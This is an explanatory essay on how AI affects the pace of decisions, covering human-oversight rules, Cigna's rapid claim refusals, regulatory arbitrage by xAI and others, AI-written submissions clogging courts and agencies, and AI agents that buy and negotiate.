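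The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no minimum time for a review, so an employer could comply and still let software sort job applications in seconds.

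The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### How many seconds a reviewer has

Suppose an office has ten reviewers, and each can spend six hours a day on cases. Together they have 216,000 seconds. The time for each case is that total divided by the number of cases:

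| Cases a day | Time for each case |
|---|---|
| 120 | 30 minutes |
| 1,200 | 3 minutes |
| 12,000 | 18 seconds |
| 180,000 | 1.2 seconds |

If AI prepares 100 times as many cases and the office still decides them all on the day they arrive, the time for each review falls from 30 minutes to 18 seconds. A person still approves every case, and no applicant waits longer.

The office could instead require at least ten minutes for each case. Ten reviewers could then decide 360 cases a day. If 1,200 arrived each day, the queue would grow by 840 a day, and after 20 working days a new case would wait about 47 working days. Requiring human review therefore slows decisions only if something also prevents the office from shortening each review.

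### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The bottom row of the table matches a pace that ProPublica reported in 2023 at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In many states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx process compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags pairs that aren't on an approved list. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 flagged claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

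At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for two months. Even 1.2 seconds may overstate the attention each claim received, because the doctors approved refusals in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to approve 50.

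Slower review had protected patients. Having a nurse and a doctor process a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many small claims. PxDx made refusals cheap. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save $2.4 million, and it went on to add the test.

Correcting a refusal still took months. One patient appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed the patient's medical record and found that the test had been necessary. Cigna eventually paid. It expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal PxDx refusals.

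Cigna (2023) accused the media of misrepresenting a process that speeds up payments to doctors. In a longer reply, Cigna says PxDx applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that patients have already received the treatment, and that 94 percent of the claims go through automatically. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a new diagnosis code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for it. Cigna also says PxDx only matches codes and doesn't use algorithms or AI.

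These points limit the harm, but they don't contradict the reported speed. If the 94 percent figure held in those two months, the 300,000 refusals would be the remaining 6 percent of five million claims. Cigna says its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but in its reply it gives no figure for how long they take. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a doctor who approves its output without opening the file adds no medical judgment either way.

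Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The company argued that because doctors used the system, it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also noted the allegation that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

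The judge had to accept the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so his order doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. He also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that the case could continue for at least some of the other plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the court has scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027, more than four years after the patients sued.

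### The Agriculture Department

Some officials want to stop requiring a person. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contractors to do it (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back.

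Clayton (2025), in *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed*, reported that the department shrank from 110,384 employees to 90,078 by mid-June 2025, a drop of 18 percent. If an office loses 18 percent of its reviewers and its caseload stays the same, the time for a 30-minute review falls only to about 25 minutes. Rojas's own unit may have lost more than the average. Still, a hundredfold rise in agents' actions would do far more than these cuts to make individual approval impractical.

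Rojas would give agents as few privileges as possible, and let them work without a person only where the department had analyzed its networks, managed the risks and set up a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. The department would also monitor its networks and tools continuously under "zero trust", the practice of verifying every request for access, even from inside the network.

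Ajay Phogat, a senior technology adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and favored keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child and said whoever does so is still responsible for the consequences.

Rojas's safeguards suit the security work he oversees, because an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it by mistake, however fast it works. The safeguards are less suited to judging whether a decision was fair. An agent permitted only to approve or refuse farm loans could wrongly refuse thousands of them without breaching any security limit.

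### What an effective reviewer needs

The outside doctor in the vitamin D case had the patient's record and time to read it. A reviewer without the record can check only whether the software followed its own rules. But time and information may not be enough if the reviewer has reasons to agree with the system. ProPublica found that Cigna sends its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they have handled, though Cigna says the directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

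Reviewers also need the authority to reject the software's advice. If approving it takes one click but rejecting it takes a page of reasons and a supervisor's consent, busy staff will approve more than they should. And someone must be responsible for the result. Romanchuk and Bondar warned that nobody may be responsible when approvers can't understand what they approve. Holding reviewers responsible without giving them time to read the cases just lets the office blame them for mistakes they had little chance of catching.

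An office can test its reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their queue. If they catch 10 of 50, they are missing 80 percent of such errors. Counting how often reviewers overrule the software is less informative, since a low number could mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers aren't checking its decisions.

If there isn't enough time for every case, the office has to choose which ones people will read. Ten reviewers facing 12,000 refusals a day could spend ten minutes on each of 360 chosen at random. If 1 percent of the refusals were wrong, they would see three or four of the day's 120 errors. That might reveal a pattern within days, but it would not help most of the people wrongly refused. The office could instead review a refusal whenever the applicant asked. If 5 percent asked, as Cigna expected, the reviewers would have six minutes for each of 600 cases, but nobody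 would check the refusals of people who didn't know they could object.

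## Moving to faster jurisdictions and around approvals

A company that expects a slow review can sometimes arrange its business so that it doesn't need one. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under a less demanding rule or regulator. It is often legal, and companies do it in several ways:

- moving the activity, for example by building a factory in another state;
- moving the legal entity, by incorporating elsewhere while the staff and buildings stay where they are;
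- choosing the court, when more than one could hear a dispute;
- relabelling the activity so that it fits an exemption;
- starting first and seeking permission later.

Any of these can save a lot of time. For instance, the federal court that covers Philadelphia gets civil cases to trial in about a third of the time Manhattan's takes, so a plaintiff who can sue in either could save years.

### The argument that the fastest place sets the pace

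A slow approval holds up only those who can't avoid it. Avoiding one takes research into other jurisdictions' rules and often a new application. AI makes both easier because it can search hundreds of rulebooks and adapt one application to many offices. Companies would then act at the pace of the fastest jurisdiction they find acceptable, and slow offices elsewhere would matter less.

Suppose approval times are spread evenly between 6 and 42 months, and a company can't tell in advance which offices are quick. If it applies to n offices at once and uses the first approval it gets, its average wait in months is:

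6 + 36/(n + 1)

One application takes 24 months on average. With five, the wait falls to 12 months, and with 50, to 6.7. Most of the gain comes from the first few applications, which a large company could prepare without AI. AI would make more difference to small companies that can't afford the lawyers. The example also depends on every location suiting the company equally well, which is rarely true of anything that needs land, power or customers nearby.

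AI can already do parts of this work, such as sorting thousands of regulations and checking long applications. But there is little direct evidence that companies use it to find faster jurisdictions or exemptions. Any that do would have little reason to publicize it, so it may be happening without being reported.

### xAI's first Memphis data center

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set up its Colossus data center in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others had told the company that the project would take 24 months. xAI built it in 122 days and doubled its size in another 92. Using an existing building saved much of the usual construction time.

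A large new grid connection can take years, so xAI avoided the queue by generating some of its own power with gas turbines. But turbines pollute the air and may need a different permit. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) says the company installed 35 turbines without permits. The county health department treated them as temporary equipment, exempt for 364 days. In July 2025, about a year after the data center began operating, the department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines.

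The civil rights organization NAACP and a local group appealed the permit, but the county's air pollution board upheld it 6 to 1 on December 15, 2025, Tri-State Defender reported. xAI's lawyer called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud", and the health department's lawyer said federal officials had advised that the turbines needed no permit. xAI had already removed the temporary turbines, which counted in its favor and meant the appeal came too late to affect the pollution that had prompted much of the opposition.

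### Across the state line

xAI's second data center, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but much of its power comes from a gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit over the plant, describes how quickly it went up. An xAI subsidiary bought the land in July 2025. On July 25, an xAI vice president wrote to Mississippi's environmental regulator about the plan. The regulator replied four days later, and the first turbines arrived three days after that.

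According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the regulator considered the turbines exempt because they were "mobile", since each sat on a trailer, and "temporary", since each would stay for less than 12 months. Mississippi later issued a permit (NAACP press statement, 2026). The NAACP asked the court to halt the turbines in a brief dated May 6 (NAACP, 2026).

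| Event | Date | Days since the first turbines arrived |
|---|---|---|
| First three turbines on site | August 1, 2025 | 0 |
| 18 turbines on site | October 31, 2025 | 91 |
| 27 turbines on site | January 3, 2026 | 155 |
| Mississippi issues an air permit | March 10, 2026 | 221 |
| NAACP sues | April 14, 2026 | 256 |
| NAACP asks the court to halt the turbines | May 6, 2026 | 278 |
| Judge rules that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources | October 30, 2026 | 455 |

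Nitrogen oxides from gas turbines help form smog, and the NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit roughly 1,700 tons a year. Ozone in the area already exceeds the federal limit. By November 2025, xAI's consultants had told the regulator that all the turbines were running with pollution controls, some with catalytic systems that remove nitrogen oxides and the others with water injection. But federal permitting for a plant this size would have required the best available controls from the start and allowed the public to comment before xAI built anything.

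It isn't clear that xAI chose Mississippi because of its regulator. The timing fits that explanation, since opponents in Memphis were fighting the first site's turbines when the subsidiary bought the Southaven land. But the Memphis health department had also let temporary turbines run without a permit, so calling turbines "temporary" avoided a permit in both states. People did the regulatory work that the complaint describes. The vice president wrote the first letter, and a consulting firm handled much of the later correspondence, as companies could have done long before AI.

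### How the mobile label fared

Federal law limited what xAI could gain by crossing the state line. Each state writes its own clean air plan, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve it, and Mississippi's plan adopts the federal permit rules for large polluters. The complaint quotes a federal standard under which a turbine mounted on a vehicle for portability can still count as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while it works. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the plaintiffs say the Southaven turbines each weigh more than 200,000 pounds and are about 100 feet long.

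In October 2026, Judge Debra Brown found that Mississippi's regulator had given xAI its view, which the court didn't have to follow. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules. The ruling let the case continue but didn't decide what xAI must do. An exemption from a friendly regulator can therefore get a project started quickly and still fail later in court.

On June 15, the Justice Department, with support from the Pentagon, asked to join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI and have it dismissed. The same day, xAI argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The court ruled on October 19 that the department couldn't dismiss the suit on its own authority, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*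 (2026). Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, said the plant could by then emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about three times the estimate in the complaint. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

The possible fines are unlikely to deter a company in a hurry. The Clean Air Act allows up to $124,426 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting the 221 days until Mississippi issued its permit could bring a fine of up to about $27.5 million. If a data center cost $10 billion and its investors expected a return of 10 percent a year, each idle day would cost them about $2.7 million, or 22 times the maximum daily fine for one violation. The court could find several violations, but an order to stop the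 turbines would matter more. Earthjustice's case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, lists no decision on the request for such an order. Its latest update is the October 30 ruling.

### Changing the rules on exemptions and early starts

The EPA has narrowed one of these routes. Its January 2026 rule, described in *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), creates a category of temporary turbines that may stay for up to 24 months with less paperwork. If a turbine stays longer, the EPA treats it as never having been temporary. The owner also can't swap in another turbine to restart the 24 months.

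But the EPA may make the "mobile" label easier to use. The law firm Clark Hill explains that portable turbines would not need a preconstruction permit if the agency confirmed that they are mobile sources. Collins and Boudreau (2026) report in *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* that in March 2026 the EPA's air chief said the agency was considering such a policy for large generators at data centers. A new rule could allow what Judge Brown found the present rules do not allow.

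Splitting a project is another form of relabelling. In areas that meet federal air standards, the strictest permit rules generally apply to plants like Southaven's only if they could emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year. A plant emitting 1,700 tons could stay below that threshold if it counted as seven separate plants. Regulators can prevent this by adding up the emissions of neighboring equipment with the same owner. The Sierra Club complains in *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) that data centers get several permits for "minor" sources, which can hide their combined pollution. Rives (2026) reports in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* that an EPA proposal would let each state decide whether the public may comment on some air permits. That would give companies more reason to compare states.

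In May 2026, the EPA also proposed letting companies start some work before they have a federal air permit. These permits often take a year or more, according to Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026). Under the proposal, a company could clear land, dig and put up many ordinary buildings while it waits, but couldn't install the equipment that pollutes. Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) notes that the builder "assumes the risk" that the permit is later refused. If a permit takes 12 months and the building 18, overlapping them could save a year without shortening the review. Starting early could still weaken the review, because an official may find it harder to refuse a permit once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the site.

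### A zone that sells speed

Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, attracts companies by letting those in regulated industries adopt the rules of an approved foreign country or propose their own. A 2013 Honduran law let such zones set many of their own regulations. The American startup Minicircle used Próspera to offer a gene therapy that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved.

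In 2022 the Honduran Congress repealed the law that had allowed the zone, and in September 2024 the country's supreme court declared such zones unconstitutional. Próspera kept operating, and its developer sought almost $11 billion from Honduras through international arbitration. Such claims can make it costly for a government to close a zone, even after voters and judges have turned against it.

Próspera's rules also don't apply outside the zone. A patient can fly to Roatán for the therapy, but Minicircle can't market it in the US without FDA approval. A company might still save time by running early trials in a faster jurisdiction, because the FDA accepts some foreign data.

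### Tesla's move to Texas

In January 2024, a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, a package then worth about $56 billion. Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. In May 2025, Texas allowed companies to set a minimum stake, as high as 3 percent of the stock, that shareholders must own before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted the 3 percent minimum within days. A stake that size was then worth roughly $30 billion, so almost no one can bring such a suit alone.

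The move protected Tesla's directors from many future lawsuits, but the pay case stayed in Delaware, where the state supreme court restored the package in December 2025. Delaware had meanwhile made some shareholder suits harder to win, partly to keep other companies from leaving. So a company can benefit from arbitrage without moving if its home state changes its rules to compete.

A company can't avoid most approvals for physical projects by changing its state of incorporation. xAI is a Nevada corporation and its subsidiary is a Wyoming company, but the Clean Air Act applies where the turbines are located.

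### Approvals that are hard to avoid

Companies can move most easily when an activity can happen almost anywhere. They can often choose where to incorporate, train an AI model or run an early drug trial. But a developer who wants to build apartments in San Francisco has to get San Francisco's permits. Mines, power lines and nuclear plants also depend on particular pieces of land, although a company may be able to choose among sites before committing to one.

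Some rules apply based on where a company's customers are, not where the company is. The EU's data protection law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and its AI Act covers foreign developers that sell their systems there. A company can avoid these rules by giving up its European customers, but few large companies would want to. Drug and aircraft makers face the same choice in the US. Approvals required to sell in a large market are therefore hard to avoid, at least for companies that need that market.

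Treaties and insurers can limit which rules a company escapes by changing jurisdictions, even when moving is easy. A shipowner can register a ship in Panama without ever taking it there. But treaties set common safety standards, and ports can inspect foreign ships and detain dangerous ones. Owners of large ships also need liability insurance to enter most ports, and an insurer can refuse to cover a badly maintained ship. Lenders have similar power over construction, since a bank may not finance a project whose permit could still fail. They have less power over a company that can fund the project with its own money.

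A company can also ignore an approval requirement for a while, even one that is hard to avoid legally. Judge Brown read the federal rules to mean that the "mobile" label never exempted the Southaven plant, but she said so 15 months after its first turbines arrived. An approval requirement will hold up a determined company only if someone can stop the work soon after it starts.

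## AI-written submissions and the queues they create

Neighbors who want to stop a power plant or a data center usually have to write an objection to a permit, a complaint to a regulator or a lawsuit. AI has made these documents much easier to write, but an official, a judge or a volunteer still has to read them. Institutions used to rely, often without meaning to, on the effort of writing to limit the number of submissions. When writing takes little effort, submissions can grow faster than the staff who read them, and everyone in the queue waits longer.

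### How the wait grows

Suppose an office can handle μ cases a month on average and receives λ. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The model treats the office as a single reader who takes cases one at a time, in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random and independently of one another, handling times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), both rates stay constant, and nobody gives up waiting. The formula holds only if λ is smaller than μ. For an office that can handle 100 cases in a 30-day month, it gives:

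| Cases arriving each month | Average time to completion |
|---|---|
| 80 | 1.5 days |
| 95 | 6 days |
| 99 | 30 days |
| 105 | No stable average, because the backlog keeps growing |

When the caseload rises 19 percent, from 80 cases a month to 95, the average case takes four times as long. The office spends only 0.3 days working on each case, and the rest is waiting time. At 80 cases a month, it has enough slack to catch up after a busy week. At 95 it has little, though the queue would take more than a year to reach its full length. At 105, the backlog grows by about five cases a month, so after five years it would be roughly 300 cases and a new applicant would wait about three months.

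Longer submissions have the same effect as more submissions. If the office still receives 80 cases a month but each takes 20 percent longer to handle, its capacity falls to about 83 and the average time rises from 1.5 days to nine. Real offices may respond by reading faster, which shortens the queue but can make the decisions worse.

### Lawsuits by people without lawyers

The most detailed evidence comes from US federal courts. For about two decades, roughly 11 percent of non-prisoner civil cases involved people without lawyers. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025, with the number of such cases rising to 41,490 from an earlier average of 23,210 a year. Plaintiffs account for the increase. The number of defendants representing themselves fell slightly, so the figures show no sign that AI is helping more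 people answer lawsuits against them.

Everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, so Shah and Levy have no comparison group and don't claim to prove that AI caused the rise. But the pattern is consistent with AI as a cause. Self-representation rose sharply in civil rights and foreclosure cases, where much of the work is writing the complaint, and hardly at all in fields such as patent infringement. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022, which makes a local cause unlikely. Changes in what people sue about may still explain some of the rise. In Vermont, for example, a group of immigration litigants contributed to an unusually large increase.

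Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark behind Pangram's reputation didn't include legal text, and that such tools can wrongly flag people who write in a second language. That Pangram flagged only one of the 800 older complaints is good evidence that it rarely mistakes human legal writing for AI, but it doesn't settle the concern about second-language writers. Because the 2026 sample has only 200 complaints, the true share for that year could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 24 percent.

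State courts, which handle most American lawsuits, may have more AI-written complaints. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers adjusted their detection method for legal documents and found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection cases.

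Federal judges have more to read, but cases don't yet take visibly longer. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158 percent more docket entries (which include filings, orders and hearings) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Cases with lawyers on both sides generated 23 percent more entries each. Yet the share of self-represented cases that finished within 180 days barely changed. Judges may have had some slack, or they may now spend less time on each document. Full-year figures look similar, but they leave out cases filed in 2025, when the volume of documents rose most.

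Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that unresolved individual claims in British employment tribunals rose by 55 percent to 64,000 in the year to March. Judges say AI is making submissions more numerous and more complex. Layoffs or changes in employment law could also bring in more claims.

### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist, and someone has to search for each one before the judge can disregard it. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has identified 2,334 cases involving invented material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and stood at 117 partway through the fourth.

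Charlotin largely credits better AI models. But courts often rule months after a filing, and Charlotin adds decisions to the database as they come to light, so the latest counts may still rise. Accurate citations don't shorten the queue by themselves, because a judge can quickly dismiss a reference to an imaginary case but may need an afternoon to assess a long, fluent brief that cites real ones.

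### Complaints, objections and public comments

Government offices report similar growth. Researcher Chris Schmitz calls it "agentic flooding" and has examined 84 possible examples in 11 jurisdictions, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026). In most of these, submissions were roughly flat until 2022 and have grown at an increasing rate since. Complaints to the UK's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, and complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose fivefold.

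Schmitz doesn't claim that AI caused these increases, and some have other likely causes. The British government ran a campaign encouraging tenants to complain about bad housing, and American credit repair firms file complaints in bulk for their customers.

Submissions are also getting longer. British local government lawyers say that complaints that once ran to two pages are now often ten times that length, according to BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, and Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests last year. The evidence that AI wrote this material comes mostly from the impressions of the people who read it. A caseworker for one member of Parliament thinks AI writes about half of the emails her office receives.

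Planning offices may be the next to see longer queues. A British service called Objector sells AI-written objections to planning applications for £45. If many neighbors use such services, councils will have more to read before they can approve a building, which could offset some of the time that tools such as PlanAssist save.

A campaign can flood an agency with comments without using a language model. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were fake. Many repeated the same wording, so analysts could group them. AI can word each comment differently, which makes a campaign by one company harder to tell from the views of thousands of people.

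### Papers and patents

Submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rose from about 11,600 for its 2025 meeting to about 19,500 for 2026. Nature reported in November 2025 that the makers of Pangram, an AI-detection tool, judged about 1 percent of the 2026 papers and 21 percent of the peer reviews to be fully written by AI. Papers written entirely by AI therefore explain little of the growth. The field has grown, and AI may help researchers finish more papers. Some reviewers also seem to leave the reading to AI. That keeps the queue moving, but authors may get decisions that no expert has thought through.

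The evidence is weaker for patents because the US patent office doesn't generally require applicants to disclose that AI drafted an application. The number of applications alone doesn't show whether a rise came from cheaper drafting, more inventions or companies filing before a fee increase.

### Security reports at curl

A small team maintains curl, a free program that transfers data in phones, cars, televisions and many other products, and checks every report of a security flaw in it. Before 2025, more than 15 percent of reports described a real vulnerability, according to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent, partly because people sent in plausible AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. The maintainers then had to examine more than 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, up from about seven.

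AI can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful increase. Stenberg suspected the reward money was a large part of the problem, and curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Reports fell at first, but by spring they were arriving at more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate, and their quality was much better.

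The better reports created more work, because the maintainers have to fix each real flaw, find out when it entered the code and publish a warning. In one batch of 45 AI findings, Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs. They rejected only four as wrong, so filtering out false reports would have done little to shorten that queue.

### Valid claims that used to cost too much

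Many of the new legal claims may also be valid. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) argues that people never pursue most of their legal claims because doing so costs too much. If AI lets them sue, a longer queue partly reflects claims from people who previously couldn't afford to bring them.

Outcomes in federal court give some support to this view. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900 in 2025, and dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Because the mix of outcomes stayed much the same, Shah and Levy see little sign that the new cases are weaker. But some defendants may settle weak suits just to end them, and self-represented parties still win outright less than 1 percent of the time.

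*The New Pro Se* (2026), another study of federal lawsuits, found that complaints flagged as AI-written were more likely to be dismissed, and at an earlier stage. The two results are compatible, because people who use AI may do worse than others without lawyers but be too few to change the overall mix much. A bad document can also contain a good claim. If a tenant reports a dangerous leak but cites a case that a chatbot made up, an office that rejects the document for its citation leaves the leak unrepaired.

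### Responses and the people they exclude

Institutions can charge a fee to limit submissions. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, about twice the median fee in state courts, and filings by people without lawyers still nearly doubled. Courts can waive the fee for poor plaintiffs, but then it no longer limits their filings. Fees work better against bulk submissions. A large company pays about $2,000 to have one US patent application filed, searched and examined, so 1,000 worthless applications would cost it $2 million. Stenberg rejected a fee for curl because small international payments are a burden to collect and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

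Limits on submissions per person avoid excluding the poor. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has accepted at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher, after some had submitted more than 40 in one round. Few researchers had exceeded six, so the limit stops extreme cases without reducing the total much. It also prevents researchers with more than six good ideas in a year from applying for all of them.

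A limit or a ban works only if the institution knows who is writing. Stenberg banned people who sent AI-written reports, but they could open new accounts the next day, LWN reported. He also asked submitters to say whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. The preprint server arXiv now generally requires first-time authors to have an endorsement from an established researcher, and a university email address alone is no longer enough. Such checks are harder to evade, but they exclude newcomers without contacts. At a complaints office, they could also deter whistleblowers who need to stay anonymous.

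Courts can punish people who submit invented citations. The penalties in Charlotin's database range from warnings and $100 fines to more than $20,000 for one lawyer. New York judges have spared non-lawyers large fines, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026), but a Florida appeals court barred one self-represented litigant from filing without a lawyer. A litigant under such an order who can't afford a lawyer can't file there at all. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports a Canadian appeal judge's warning that irrelevant AI filings also create access-to-justice problems, because judges' time is limited.

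Some institutions have temporarily stopped accepting submissions. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld did so in February 2023, when it was getting five times its usual number of stories. The curl team refused all vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, and Stenberg called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while.

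The rush of reports the team feared in August didn't come. Stenberg counted seven in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability. At the spring rate, more than 30 would have arrived while the channel was closed, so some people may never have submitted theirs. In October the team announced 22 vulnerabilities, including its third high-severity one since 2021. If someone without a contract finds a flaw that serious during a closure, its repair could start a month late. A court can't take the same risk because it has to accept lawsuits all year.

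AI can also help with the reading. Suppose 105 cases reach the office each month, 40 of them worthless, and an AI screen rejects 90 percent of the worthless cases and 5 percent of the valid ones. About 66 cases remain, and the average time falls to less than a day. But the screen turns away about three people with valid claims every month. The office could instead put doubtful cases in a slower queue, so that a person eventually reads them. Screening for AI authorship is cruder, because it penalizes people who used a chatbot to write up a valid claim and any second-language writers the detector wrongly flags.

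### Flooding the bodies that correct errors

AI can lengthen a decision cycle as well as shorten it. The effect depends on whether the institution can increase its reading capacity as fast as the volume of submissions grows. Companies can often buy more AI to read their mail. Federal courts have less freedom, because Congress fixes the number of judges and the judiciary's interim guidance bars them from using AI to draft opinions.

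Many of the bodies flooded with AI-written submissions exist to correct other people's mistakes. Courts, ombudsmen and consumer agencies hear complaints about decisions that have already taken effect, and curl's maintainers repair software already in use. When they fall behind, the harm from those mistakes usually continues. Someone who benefits from the delay could flood them on purpose, for example by answering a regulator's question with 5,000 pages.

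Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to decide claims in minutes, but its appeals office receives 105 cases a month and can hear only 100. People who are wrongly refused would get the decision sooner than before, but it would be corrected later because the appeals backlog would grow by five cases a month.

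## AI agents that trade and negotiate with each other

Courts and complaints offices have queues because people must read what AI writes. Two companies can avoid that wait if software represents both of them. If people have also authorized the software in advance and computers record the result, the companies can go from an order to a binding deal in seconds. Stock exchanges have worked this way for decades. AI agents can bargain in ordinary language, so they could extend this practice to purchases that now take emails and phone calls.

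### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a company wants 40 laptops for at most $50,000, and both the company and the sellers use AI agents.

| Step | What the agents do | What can stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The buyer's agent receives a budget, a deadline and a list of requirements | Deciding what the company needs and approving the budget |
| Search | The buyer's agent asks about models, prices and stock | Getting access to sellers that block outside agents |
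| Offer | Sellers' agents propose prices and terms | A manager's consent to an unusual discount |
| Acceptance | The buyer's agent accepts one offer | A manager's consent to a price above the agent's limit |
| Payment | The buyer's agent sends proof of its authority, and the payment network approves the charge | The transfer of money to the seller, often a day or more |
| Delivery | The seller's agent books a courier | Packing and transport |
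| Dispute | The buyer's agent files a claim with the records attached | Inspecting the goods and deciding who is right |

If searching and bargaining used to take nine days and delivery takes five, agents shorten the purchase from 14 days to about five. Faster bargaining would then save almost no time. Delivery can also take seconds if the product is electronic, such as computing time or a data file. Disputes stay slow whether the product is physical or electronic. A US credit card company, for example, can take up to 90 days to resolve a customer's complaint about a charge.

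### Permission to pay

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know that the customer authorized it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) mentions a protocol that Google developed for this with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It records permission in "mandates", documents whose cryptographic signature stops matching if anyone alters the text. Users sign the final basket if they are present at the purchase. Otherwise, they sign conditions in advance, such as a product and a maximum price, and the agent can buy once a seller meets them.

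A signed mandate can prove what the user allowed, but not that the agent chose well. An agent could spend $49,000 on 40 slow laptops and still be within the user's budget. The vaguer the user's instructions, the less the mandate helps to settle a dispute.

### Who is bound by the contract

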